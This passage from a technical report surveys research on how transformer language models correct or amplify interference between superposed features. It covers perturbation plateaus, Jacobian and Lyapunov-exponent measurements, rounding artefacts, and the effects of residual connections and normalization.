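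The exponent also describes only fairly large perturbations. Every smooth network responds almost linearly to a very small perturbation, so the squared distance at the later layer is a quadratic form and p equals 2. A value above 2 shows that feature directions stand out when a perturbation is large enough to break the plateau, but not that the network removes small errors more efficiently from some directions than from others.

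### Checking the method on known features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested their method on a small network with known features. The network uses 1,024 neurons to remove noise from inputs in which two of 4,096 to 16,384 features are active. Its connection weights are random and mostly zero, and the designers adjusted only the scale of the input and output. Each neuron applies tanh³, the cube of tanh, which is so flat near zero that an input of 0.1 gives an output of about 0.001.

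For the true feature directions, the exponent p was between 3 and 3.4, and it was highest in the network with the most features per neuron. It fell toward 2 as the directions turned away from the features, and was between 2.3 and 2.6 at a cosine similarity of about 0.8. This is close to the values for contrastive directions in language models, so the true features of those models may well have higher exponents than the candidate directions do.

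The small network shows that the method can detect error correction when it exists. It provides less evidence about language models, because its designers chose an activation function that suppresses small inputs. The argument about imperfect candidates also depends on language models having true feature directions for the candidates to approximate. If a concept has no single direction, there is no true direction that would give a higher p.

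### Features that the test misses and directions that it wrongly selects

In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to find new features by searching for the directions that maximise p. The search found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features, so they concluded that a p above 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

A later test also casts doubt on whether a feature direction must stand out under perturbation. Ferreira da Silva applied the perturbation method to the J-lens, an interpretability technique that gives each vocabulary token its own direction. In Qwen3.6-27B, the method singled out contrastive directions but not the J-lens directions for 100 pairs of Chinese words. Since other results support the J-lens, Ferreira da Silva became less confident in both the J-lens and the perturbation method.

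### General robustness and a pull toward natural activations

Training could also make a network robust for reasons unrelated to superposition. Natural activations may occupy a small, curved region of activation space, often called a *data manifold*, and later layers may pull stray activations back toward it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that this could produce plateaus without any mechanism that corrects individual features.

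*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for such a pull. They studied versions of Llama, OLMo and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and compared natural activations with artificial ones that had the same mean and covariance. At many layers, natural activations grew moderately in length, while artificial ones tended to shrink. At the layer where this difference was clearest, a randomly chosen natural activation grew more than an artificial one at least 96 percent of the time in each model.

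An activation shrinks only if a layer's output partly opposes the residual stream, which is unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions. When Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial activations into Llama, the growth rate of these activations gradually approached that of natural ones over the following layers. They interpret this as error correction spread over many layers. But an activation could recover a normal growth rate without regaining the right features.

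Finlayson and colleagues also moved between pairs of activations and measured how much the later layers stretched each part of the path. Between two natural activations, they found a zone of strong stretching that separates the two plateaus. They usually found no such zone between two artificial activations. The layers therefore keep natural activations apart as well as making them robust, much as in the illustration with A and B.

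These boundaries affect what the model writes. Finlayson and colleagues added a vector to English activations in Llama to make the model produce Chinese. With the best fixed vector length, 74.8 percent of the tokens were Chinese on general web text. The share rose to 77.9 percent when they chose the length separately for each activation, so that the shifted activation landed in the middle of the neighbouring low-stretch region. The improvement is small, but it shows that the regions help predict the model's behaviour.

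A pull toward natural activations could correct interference that creates a combination of readouts no ordinary text would produce, because later layers could move the activation back toward a familiar one. But if the interference looks like a plausible feature, such as a hint of sarcasm in a sincere review, the activation is still natural and the pull would leave the error in place. The weak plateaus that Giglemiani and colleagues found around shuffled SAE directions also fit a pull toward natural activations better than a separate threshold for each feature.

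General robustness does not easily explain why p is higher for contrastive directions than for differences between random pairs, since both are differences between natural activations. Some selectivity for concepts seems necessary. Boundaries between natural regions could provide this selectivity if they run roughly perpendicular to concept directions, so that an activation changes region when it has moved far enough along one concept. The two explanations would then describe much the same mechanism, and neither would require more features than dimensions.

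### Injected perturbations and the model's own interference

A real activation already contains errors from interference, and a plateau around it is measured with those errors present. Later layers might remove them, in which case the correct activation would lie on the same plateau and produce the same output. The layers might instead preserve them and suppress only additional changes. A perturbation experiment cannot distinguish these cases, because no one knows what the activation would be without interference.

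To observe the correction of real interference, researchers would have to find two features with overlapping directions and compare texts with and without the second feature. If later layers correct the interference, the second feature's effect on the readout of the first should shrink from layer to layer. The comparison requires good estimates of both directions at every layer, and texts in which the second feature does not change the first one's true value.

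Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found one kind of correction in ordinary runs, without injecting anything. They compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

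Training produces this pattern. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5 percent of training and visible after 21 percent. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its opposition roughly in proportion. The correction is selective, since the next layer opposed the earlier contribution in some directions and reinforced it in a smaller number.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next one removes those that do not fit the context. Some of what is removed could be interference, but it could also be plausible features that turned out to be wrong, and their measurements do not distinguish the two. A proportional response also differs from a plateau, where small errors disappear but large ones persist. The two effects seem to have different causes, since GPT-2 has clear plateaus but is one of the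 two families in which adjacent layers do not oppose each other.

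## How much each layer of a trained model stretches small differences

The plateau experiments mostly used large perturbations, often rotations of tens of degrees. Researchers can work out the effect of very small ones without injecting anything, because the software that trains networks can calculate the derivatives of any layer. Several groups have calculated these derivatives for trained language models and found layers that stretch some differences many times over, which seems at first to contradict the plateaus.

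### Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents

The *Jacobian* of a layer is the matrix J of derivatives of every output entry with respect to every input entry. A small perturbation δ of the input changes the output by approximately Jδ. As δ ranges over all vectors of length 1, Jδ traces out an ellipsoid whose half-axis lengths are the *singular values* of J. The largest, σ_max, is the most that the layer can stretch any small perturbation. For a perturbation in a random direction, the layer typically multiplies its length by the root mean square of all the singular values, which is √χ in a wide random network.

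A layer can stretch a perturbation in its worst direction, the one it stretches most, while shrinking a random perturbation. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions has one singular value of 10 and all the others are 0.9. It stretches a perturbation in its worst direction tenfold but shrinks a random one by about 9 percent.

For several layers in a row, the Jacobians multiply. The *finite-time Lyapunov exponent* of L layers is

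Λ = (1/L) ln σ_max(J_L ⋯ J₂J₁)

and e^Λ is the average factor per layer for the perturbation that grows most over the whole stack. In physics, the Lyapunov exponent is the limit of this quantity over infinitely many steps, and a positive limit is the usual sign of chaos. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a positive finite-time exponent shows only that some perturbation is larger at the end than at the start.

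### Two small models during training

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, calculated these exponents for saved training checkpoints of Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and Pythia-160M, which has 12. For each layer, Farid took ln σ_max and subtracted the logarithm of the factor by which that layer lengthened the residual stream. This *relative exponent* measures stretching beyond the general growth of the stream. The whole-stack exponent Λ has no such correction, and neither does the *coherence*,

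κ = LΛ / Σ ln σ_max(J_ℓ)

Coherence is 1 if each layer turns its most-stretched direction into the one that the next layer stretches most.

| | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative exponent of a layer | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Whole-stack exponent, per layer | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

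In Pythia-160M, training raised the worst-case stretching of an average layer, relative to the stream, from a factor of 1.8 to 8.8. The largest growth of a perturbation over the whole stack rose from about 220-fold to about 1,000-fold. It would be more than 10^13-fold if all twelve trained layers stretched the same perturbation as much as they could. In Pythia-70M, the whole-stack exponent settled within the first 3 percent of training, while the stretching in individual layers kept increasing until the end.

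Even the thousandfold figure overstates the danger, because the stream itself grows. We can estimate that growth from Farid's three figures for the trained Pythia-160M. Dividing 0.58 by 0.22 gives a mean uncorrected exponent of about 2.64 per layer. The relative exponent is 0.47 lower, so the stream's length must have grown by a factor of about e^0.47 per layer. Subtracting 0.47 from the whole-stack exponent leaves 0.11, so the worst perturbation grew only about fourfold relative to the stream. Because the published figures are rounded, this growth could be anywhere from 1.4-fold to 10-fold. The same calculation gives about eightfold before training, so training may not have increased this relative growth.

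This correction could be too large. Farid notes that a few activations in language models are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If they account for most of the stream's growth, errors in ordinary activations grew more in relative terms than calculated. The data also cover only two small models, eight prompts and contexts of 16 tokens, and they describe only the worst direction.

The stream also grows considerably in larger models. In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) found that vectors in a 40-layer Qwen model grew about 1.32-fold per layer in the first ten layers and 1.08-fold per layer after that, or roughly a hundredfold in total. They introduce a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" and conclude that language models are chaotic, partly because small changes to the initial values strongly affected the model's reasoning.

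Generated text is poor evidence of how small differences grow with depth, though, because each new token becomes part of the next input. In about 90 percent of the pairs of runs in *Chaos in reason*, a slightly perturbed model at first produced the same tokens as the unperturbed one, and the difference between their activations sometimes shrank. The runs separated quickly only after their first differing token.

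### Why strong stretching adds up to so little

Layers that each stretch strongly can have a modest combined effect. Suppose, for example, that every layer takes the component of a perturbation along a direction v and adds ten times as much along a perpendicular direction u, while the residual connection keeps what was already there. A perturbation v becomes v + 10u after one layer and v + 20u after two, because the second layer also responds only to v. After twelve layers the added part is 120u, whereas multiplying the layers' stretch factors would give 10^12. The coherence is about 0.17, close to that of the trained Pythia-160M.

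Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, found signs of this arrangement in larger models. They calculated the Jacobians of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 short texts. For each layer, they compared the 64 directions it stretches most with the 64 directions it turns them into. Llama's early layers scored about 0.04, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets score 0.016. The overlap between the directions one layer writes most strongly and those the next layer stretches most was also about the level of chance.

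That lack of overlap between neighbouring layers already existed in OLMo before training. The falling coherence in Pythia may therefore have a different cause from the one Farid suggests, which is that the layers' directions moved apart. In the example, coherence also falls when each layer simply writes more, to 0.30 if each layer writes twice as much as it reads and 0.17 if it writes ten times as much.

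Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, seem to report the opposite. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, the most-stretched directions of different layers became more aligned during training. But they left out the residual connection and tested whether two layers share both their input directions and their output directions. In the example, all twelve layers read v and write u, so they would pass this test perfectly even though errors only add.

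This kind of alignment still matters for interference, because errors add up directly when many layers write them along the same direction with the same sign.

### Worst directions and typical ones

Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 Llama layers and calculated the effective rank of the product. They applied Bereska and colleagues' feature-counting formula to the squared singular values and got 6.7. They conclude from this that only about seven of the 4,096 input directions survive to the end. In OLMo, training lowered the effective rank from about 326 to about 42.

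The conclusion about survival is too strong. If seven directions grew a thousandfold and the other 4,089 passed through unchanged, the effective rank would be about 7 even though the network had lost nothing. A low effective rank shows only that a few directions dominate the growth. This is fairly harmless for interference, since later readouts can avoid seven directions with little loss.

In Llama's middle layers, only 17 to 30 percent of the Jacobian's eigenvalues had a magnitude above 1, which suggests that these layers shrink most directions. However, small differences can grow even when no eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1. In the example with u and v, every eigenvalue is exactly 1, however much the layers write. Fernando and Guitchounts also averaged the Jacobians over texts before calculating the eigenvalues. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues,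 2026) shows for four language models that the singular values of an averaged Jacobian can differ considerably from those of the individual Jacobians.

The singular values for a single input show more clearly how the worst direction differs from a typical one. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) calculated them from the input embedding to the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B for the prompt "The capital of France is". The largest was 615, the second 387, the fiftieth 31, and the smallest almost zero. Even if every other value were as large as these allow, a random perturbation would typically grow at most 53-fold, so the worst direction grows at least eleven times as much as a random one. Growth in the worst direction corresponds to an exponent of 0.20 per layer, again not corrected for the growth of the residual stream.

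### Which parts of a layer amplify

*Chaos in reason* reports stretching by component in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The MLP's largest singular value was above 1 in every layer. The MLP's average squared stretching, which describes random directions, was also above 1 in all but the first few layers.

A perturbation changes the value vectors of the perturbed tokens, which attention averages as before, and it also changes the attention weights, so the model draws on different tokens. According to *Chaos in reason*, only the change in the attention weights can amplify an error beyond what the fixed value and output matrices do. The largest singular value for the whole text was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens.

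Copying an error across tokens could produce the same square root. If N tokens all attend to one perturbed token, each receives the same error, so the total length of the error across tokens grows by a factor of √N even though no single token has a larger error. In Farid's 16-token contexts, this copying could contribute a factor of up to four in a layer.

Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token through the layers on its own, so their calculation excludes copying between tokens. It also excludes changes in the attention weights, because the weight is always 1 when there is only one token to attend to.

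The figures for the separate sublayers also leave out normalization, which divides a perturbation by the root mean square S of the stream's entries. If an MLP multiplies the squared length of a random perturbation by 4 and S is 10, the MLP's response has 4/100 of the original squared length. The residual connection adds this response to the existing perturbation, and if the two are perpendicular, the total length grows by about 2 percent. If S is below 1, normalization enlarges the perturbation instead. Normalization also removes the part of the perturbation that points along the activation, but this is a tiny fraction of a random perturbation.

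A layer can therefore barely change the size of an error even if its MLP, taken alone, amplifies errors. This helps explain why perturbations in the same model stayed about the same size through the middle layers.

### Model or arithmetic

Islam and colleagues also injected perturbations of different sizes into Llama and divided the change in the output by the size of the perturbation. At a size of 0.1, this ratio followed the singular values, so perturbations grew most along the direction with the largest singular value. At 10^-10, the direction hardly mattered. Perturbations seemed to grow greatly even along directions with singular values near zero, and some apparent gains exceeded a million.

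Most of this effect comes from rounding. Adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers near 0.01 are about 10^-9 apart. A perturbation of size 10^-10 spread over 4,096 entries changes each by about 10^-12, so nearly all entries round back to their old values, and the output often stays identical. Occasionally a few entries round to the next available number, later calculations round differently, and the output changes by an amount that has little to do with the perturbation's size. On one set of prompts, the largest change was about 10^-4, which divided by 10^-10 gives a gain of about a million.

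Other results support this explanation. Islam and colleagues found that the jumps appeared at larger perturbations in 16-bit arithmetic and at smaller ones in 64-bit arithmetic, although the derivative of the underlying function doesn't depend on the number format. Along the worst direction, a single measurement gave a gain above 900, but averaging 100 runs with slightly different added noise gave about 600, close to the true singular value of 615. In *Chaos in reason*, the difference in the middle layers was proportional to the starting perturbation only down to a floor that matched the spacing of 16-bit numbers.

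The million-fold gains are therefore artefacts of the arithmetic. The Jacobian results of Farid and of Fernando and Guitchounts largely avoid this problem because they use derivatives calculated by the chain rule rather than by subtracting two nearly equal outputs.

The model influences how much rounding errors matter, because its layers stretch them like any other error. Islam and colleagues chose an input for which two next tokens were almost tied, then varied it in steps of 10^-10. The preferred token differed in about 16 percent of pairs of neighbouring points. Interference is normally far larger than rounding error, so these results provide little direct evidence about it.

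### How a network can both stretch and flatten

The regions of identical output that Islam and colleagues found are a rounding effect, and they are much too small to explain activation plateaus. They are typically about 10^-10 wide, while a real activation in GPT-2 can rotate by about 40 degrees before the predictions change much.

Much of the apparent conflict between results showing stretching and results showing plateaus disappears when both are measured on the same scale. A perturbation that starts at 1 percent of the length of the residual stream vector and grows fourfold relative to it, as one in the most-stretched direction may in Pythia-160M, ends at 4 percent. Plateau experiments often plot the change as a fraction of the distance between two different texts, so a curve with a change this small looks almost flat. A random perturbation would grow even less.

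Stretching can also depend on where the activation lies. Farid describes a 2023 study in which Storm and colleagues mapped finite-time exponents across the inputs of small image classifiers and found large values along narrow ridges between the classes. Finlayson and colleagues found a similar zone of strong stretching between pairs of natural activations in language models. A large exponent at an activation could therefore mean that a boundary lies nearby in one direction, while the output changes little in most others.

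A Jacobian describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an activation, so it can't show how far away such a boundary is. Plateau experiments can measure that distance, but only along the directions the experimenter tries.

### What interference resembles

A layer that reads its input features inaccurately writes slightly wrong amounts of many new features. The resulting error is a sum of many feature directions with small coefficients, usually of unrelated signs. There is no particular reason to expect this sum to point along the direction that later layers stretch most, so exponents for that direction are a poor estimate of how typical interference grows. They are more relevant to rare inputs on which many errors align.

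Growth along random directions is a better guide to how interference grows, but it may be an underestimate, because trained layers tend to respond more strongly to concept directions than to random ones. The size of the error also matters. In the example at the start of the report, interference was about a tenth of a feature's own contribution. Whether later layers remove an error of that size depends on how wide the flat regions are, which a derivative does not measure. A small but finite perturbation made of many feature directions is the closest match to interference.

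To test such a perturbation, an experimenter could collect directions for several hundred concepts and set one aside, for example "this text is French". Each of the other directions should have a similar effect in different texts. Ostrow and colleagues provide a measure of this, context coherence. It is the length of a direction's average effect over many texts, divided by the average length of its effects in the individual texts. The ratio is 1 if the effects are identical and 0 if they cancel out.

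The experimenter would then add a tenth of the usual amount of each remaining direction at an early layer, with random signs, using 32-bit arithmetic. At every later layer, a probe would measure how much the readout for "French" had changed, as a fraction of the normal difference between French and other texts. If this fraction rose with depth, the error would be building up, and if it fell, the model would be correcting the error. Repeating the test with a random direction of the same length would show whether the model treats mixtures of features differently from random perturbations. A perturbation along "French" alone would show whether the feature persists in later layers.

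Repeating the test with errors of several sizes would show whether the model shrinks every error by the same fraction or removes only small ones, as the rounding steps in the mathematical constructions do. Because the test injects these errors, researchers would still have to confirm the result on texts whose interference differs naturally.

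## What residual connections and normalization do to interference

Residual connections and normalization both make deep models easier to train, but neither can tell a feature from its interference.

### What the addition carries forward

Suppose an early layer writes a feature of size 1 into a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, and any later writes along that direction are side effects of writing other features. After 48 layers, the feature's own contribution to its readout is still exactly 1. The residual connections also carry forward everything else in the stream, so the per-layer gain g is 1 for both the feature and its interference.

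If each layer writes ten new features of size 1 along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, it adds interference of about √(10/4,096), or 0.05. With random signs, the interference from 48 layers adds up to 0.05 × √48, or about 0.35. A readout that counts a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5 would then be wrong about 7 percent of the time.

A feature is guaranteed to pass through unchanged only in this direct copy. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that adding a vector to the stream at one layer also changes what every later sublayer writes, usually in a nonlinear way. These changes can amplify an error or cancel it, so the residual connection alone does not determine what happens to interference.

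### Why normalization leaves the ratio unchanged

If S is the root mean square of the stream's entries, reading feature i after RMSNorm gives

v_i·h / S = (own contribution) / S + (interference) / S

Dividing by S = 5 reduces a feature of size 1 to 0.2 and interference of 0.35 to 0.07, so the signal-to-noise ratio is still about 2.9. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, but this affects only one direction out of 4,096. Both kinds of normalization usually also multiply each entry by a learned constant, but a readout could include those constants in its own weights.

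The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the residual stream by the square root of the number of sublayer outputs it contains. RMSNorm gives almost the same result for a vector and a rescaled copy of it, so the sublayers receive nearly the same inputs as they would without the division. The division makes the stream several times shorter but leaves the interference in each readout just as large relative to the feature.

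An operation can improve the ratio of signal to interference only if it scales large and small values by different factors. For example, ReLU(x − 0.5) turns a readout of 1 into 0.5 and a readout of 0.35 into 0. The softmax step in attention can have a similar effect because it exponentiates scores. If the right token has a score of 8 and interference gives another token a score of 1.6, the ratio of their weights is about 600 to 1. If the scores are 1 and 0.2, which are also in a 5 to 1 ratio, the ratio of the weights is only about 2.2 to 1.

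Normalization therefore helps indirectly, by keeping values at a scale where such operations work. Without it, doubling the norm of the residual stream would raise interference from 0.35 to 0.7, past the ReLU's threshold.

Normalization also introduces a small error. If one token has 40 equally strong active features and another has 80, the second token's stream is about √2 times as long, so after normalization each of its features looks 29 percent smaller than the first token's. *Massive activations*, a few entries far larger than the rest, shrink the other features in the same way, but much more. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the size of the stream as having almost no effect on the forward pass, although it does affect the gradients during training.

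### How the stream grows in trained models

With random weights, the stream's mean square grows in proportion to depth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) reports faster growth in several trained models. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the stream's length grew by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) also reports growth in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

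Heimersheim and Turner suggest that a layer cannot easily cancel old features because it receives only the normalized stream. Layers could instead overshadow old features by making each layer's new features 4.5 percent larger than the previous layer's. The weights partly support this. In GPT-2 XL, the attention weights grew with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When the researchers fed random normalized vectors to the MLPs in layers 30 to 43, the outputs also grew exponentially from layer to layer.

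Overshadowing doesn't remove interference but shifts it from new features to old ones. The table extends the 48-layer example to layers whose writes grow or shrink with depth, and gives the interference relative to the feature's own size:

| Size of each layer's writes | Interference in a feature from before layer 1 | Interference in a feature from layer 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.35 | 0.35 |
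| Growing by 4.5 percent per layer | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| Shrinking as 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the layer number | 0.11 | 0.73 |

When writes grow with depth, new features are always easy to read, but old ones gradually get lost in the noise. The calculation probably overstates this loss in GPT-2 XL, because it assumes that each write is unrelated to the existing stream. Heimersheim and Turner found that unrelated writes of the observed size would have made the stream grow much less than it did. The writes must therefore point partly along the stream, and that part amplifies old features together with their interference.

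A stream of constant length can contain just as much interference. The original transformer normalized the stream after each addition, a design that *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares with normalizing before each sublayer, which is now common. If each write is perpendicular to the stream and 30 percent as long as it, normalizing after the addition shrinks everything already there by about 4.5 percent per layer. Old features then fade relative to new ones exactly as in the second row of the table.

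### Deep layers that change little

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that the growing residual stream makes deep layers ineffective. Because of normalization, a sublayer's response to a small change shrinks as the stream grows, unless larger weights make up for it. The layer's Jacobian then approaches the identity matrix, so small differences pass through almost unchanged. In LLaMA2-7B, the Jacobians averaged over tokens became almost diagonal in deep layers.

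Sun and colleagues also removed single layers from several models that normalize before each sublayer. Many layers beyond the 18th made little difference to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In BERT-Large, which normalizes after each addition, deep layers mattered more than early ones. Two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalized showed the same contrast, so the placement of normalization probably explains much of the difference.

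A layer that acts exactly as the identity adds no new interference and corrects none. Small departures from the identity could still matter because their effects compound across layers. If each of 40 layers removed 3 percent of the interference, only about 30 percent would remain. Averaging Jacobians over tokens can also hide corrections specific to one input, because these would differ from token to token.

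*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examines Llama 3.1 70B in more detail, mostly using ten mathematics problems. Relative to the length of the residual stream, the layers' contributions dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, but it changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. This need not contradict the MMLU result, because the output probabilities can shift without changing which answer the model picks.

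Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the prediction for the next token, in steps that depend little on one another. This gives errors less opportunity to compound. Interference written in layer 60 can still distort the final prediction, but few later computations build on it.

Researchers disagree about whether the size of the residual stream causes this pattern. Sun and colleagues' LayerNorm Scaling reduces the stream's growth by dividing each sublayer's normalized input by the square root of the layer's number. It lowered the loss in models of up to 7 billion parameters. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also found that output variance rose and layers became less useful as models of fixed width grew deeper. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling did not make its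 models use their later layers more.

LayerNorm Scaling affects interference roughly as the last row of the table describes, at least before training adjusts the weights. It protects old features from interference but leaves new ones more exposed to it.

### Models without LayerNorm

If normalization removed interference, a trained model should perform worse without normalization. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed it from GPT-2 small, and Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced each token's own standard deviation with a fixed average, which makes the normalization step linear. They removed one normalization step at a time and fine-tuned the model between removals.

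On text filtered to resemble GPT-2's training data, the models without LayerNorm had a loss only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model with LayerNorm. More fine-tuning did not close the gap. GPT-2 Large also kept its activation plateaus without LayerNorm. LayerNorm therefore can't be the main thing that flattens small errors in these models, unless the fine-tuning created a replacement. Baroni and colleagues measured loss, not interference, so they could have missed a small change in interference.

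Removing every LayerNorm at once damaged the model beyond repair, and some gradual attempts failed because gradients exploded. On unfiltered text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a median loss of 1.09 but a mean of about 130, because it was extremely overconfident on very few passages. A final normalization step limits the size of the output scores, and therefore the loss that any one token can cause.

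Normalization also lets components affect each other even when their directions don't overlap. GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons", which raise all output scores about equally. An equal increase doesn't change the probabilities by itself, but the long vector these neurons add makes the residual stream longer, so normalization scales it down more. This shrinks the differences between scores and makes the model less certain. Without LayerNorm, these neurons stopped having any effect.

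This coupling is strong enough to distort the results of interpretability methods. A common estimate of an attention head's direct contribution to the output treats the divisor S as fixed. In GPT-2 small, the average error of these estimates was about half the size of the average true effect, and in the version without LayerNorm it was zero. Another approximation, which uses gradients to predict the effect of replacing an activation, was no more accurate without LayerNorm, so other nonlinear steps must cause most of its error.

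### Redesigned residual connections

Several recent models replace the plain addition. *Hyper-connections*, for example, split the residual stream into several parallel streams, which every layer mixes with learned weights. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this with four streams in a 27-billion-parameter model and found that the mixing steps together could amplify a signal up to about 3,000-fold. A gain of 14 percent per step over sixty steps is enough to produce that.

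The constrained version, mHC, requires all mixing weights to be nonnegative and every row and column of the mixing matrix to sum to one, so mixing preserves the average of the streams. The algorithm meets these conditions only approximately, so the largest combined gain was about 1.6 instead of 1.

Mixing multiplies an entire stream by a number, so it amplifies features and interference by the same factor. This fits the benchmark results, in which the model with unconstrained mixing scored 48.9 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 43.8 for an ordinary residual connection and 51.0 for mHC. Amplification on this scale made training unstable but evidently did not make the features unreadable.

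Parallel streams could in principle reduce interference by letting a layer write different groups of features to different streams, but repeated mixing erodes this separation. If each mixing step between two streams keeps 90 percent of each and takes 10 percent from the other, the difference between them shrinks by a fifth per step, and only about 1 percent of it remains after twenty steps. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) notes that the combined mixing matrices of trained mHC models are almost uniform over 30 or more layers. Over that many layers, the streams behave much like a single one.

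Activations can also grow despite the constraint, because the weights with which a sublayer writes back to the streams can exceed one. *Motif 3* (2026) reduces these weights because repeated amplification can produce extreme activations in deep layers.

*Attention residuals* go further and let each layer choose which earlier outputs to read. In the formula given in *Depth Memory* (2026), the input to a layer is a weighted average of the earlier outputs y_i, with weights

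α_i = exp(q·RMSNorm(y_i)) / Σ_j exp(q·RMSNorm(y_j))

where q is a learned vector specific to the layer. Unlike normalization, this can improve the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose one of 48 earlier outputs contains a feature of size 1, and all 48 contain interference of 0.05. Adding them gives a ratio of about 3. If the layer gives half the weight to the output with the feature and spreads the rest evenly, the ratio rises to about 20. It can't rise further, because the layer still receives the interference within that one output.

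*Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) applies this design to a model with 48 billion parameters and reports more uniform output sizes across depth. No one seems to have measured whether such models also have less interference.

### Whether features keep their directions

Residual connections carry a feature forward without changing its direction, but later layers can cancel it or write the same information along a different direction. To test how long features last, Lawson and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder on the activations from every layer of a model. They expected its directions, called *latents*, to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones.

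Across ten million tokens, most latents were active at many layers, but for any one token a latent was often active at only one layer. Lawson and colleagues measured this spread as the variance of the layer number, weighted by how active the latent was at each layer. For a single token, the variance was about 1 to 10 percent of the same latent's variance over all tokens.

Latents may persist across more layers than these percentages suggest. A latent that is equally active in n consecutive layers has a variance in layer index of (n² − 1)/12. In a 24-layer model where total latent activity is the same at every layer, the reported percentages would be consistent with latents staying active for roughly two to seven layers, which is still much less than the full depth.

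A latent can also switch off even if the feature's copy in the stream doesn't change. The autoencoder rescaled the activations to a standard size and kept only the 32 strongest latents. If the stream grows fivefold, rescaling shrinks a feature of constant size to a fifth of its original strength, and stronger features can then displace it from the top 32. The results were similar when a linear map fitted to each layer corrected for gradual changes in the coordinates from layer to layer.

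Other methods suggest more continuity. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) found that individual coordinates of the residual stream changed smoothly from layer to layer. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) used a matrix and a constant vector to predict activations in later layers of Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B from those in earlier layers. The predictions explained a large share of the variance, though in Gemma the share fell when the gap grew from four layers to eight.

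Successful prediction shows that the information can still be recovered linearly, but the features may have changed direction, because a matrix can rotate and stretch every direction. The strongest directions also account for most of the variance, so many weaker features could change or vanish without lowering the score much.

### Erasing earlier writes

If later layers erase features that the model no longer needs, they also remove the interference those features cause. In the 48-layer example, the stream ends up with 480 features and interference of 0.35. If it kept only the features from the last four layers, the interference would be about 0.1.

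*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that after L unrelated writes of length 1, the stream has a length of about √L. A layer would therefore need to write a vector of about that length to replace the whole stream, but it can delete one feature with a write only as large as that feature.

A layer that deletes a feature has difficulty subtracting the right amount. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that normalization hides the length of each token's stream, so a layer can match it only on average. If a token's stream is 20 percent longer than average, 17 percent of the feature remains after the deletion. If the stream is 20 percent shorter, the layer subtracts too much and leaves the feature at −25 percent of its original value. If the next layer repeats the deletion, about 3 percent remains in the first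 case and 6 percent in the second. Cancelling features should therefore be more practical than Heimersheim and Turner suggest.

Some layers in trained models write vectors that partly oppose what is already in the residual stream. Heimersheim and Turner found that the stream's norm fell at certain layers in some of the models they measured, which is possible only if those layers write partly against it. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that after the first few layers, most layers in the first half of the network wrote partly against the stream, while most in the second half wrote partly along it. They interpret this as a change from erasing features to strengthening them, but warn that superposition complicates that interpretation.

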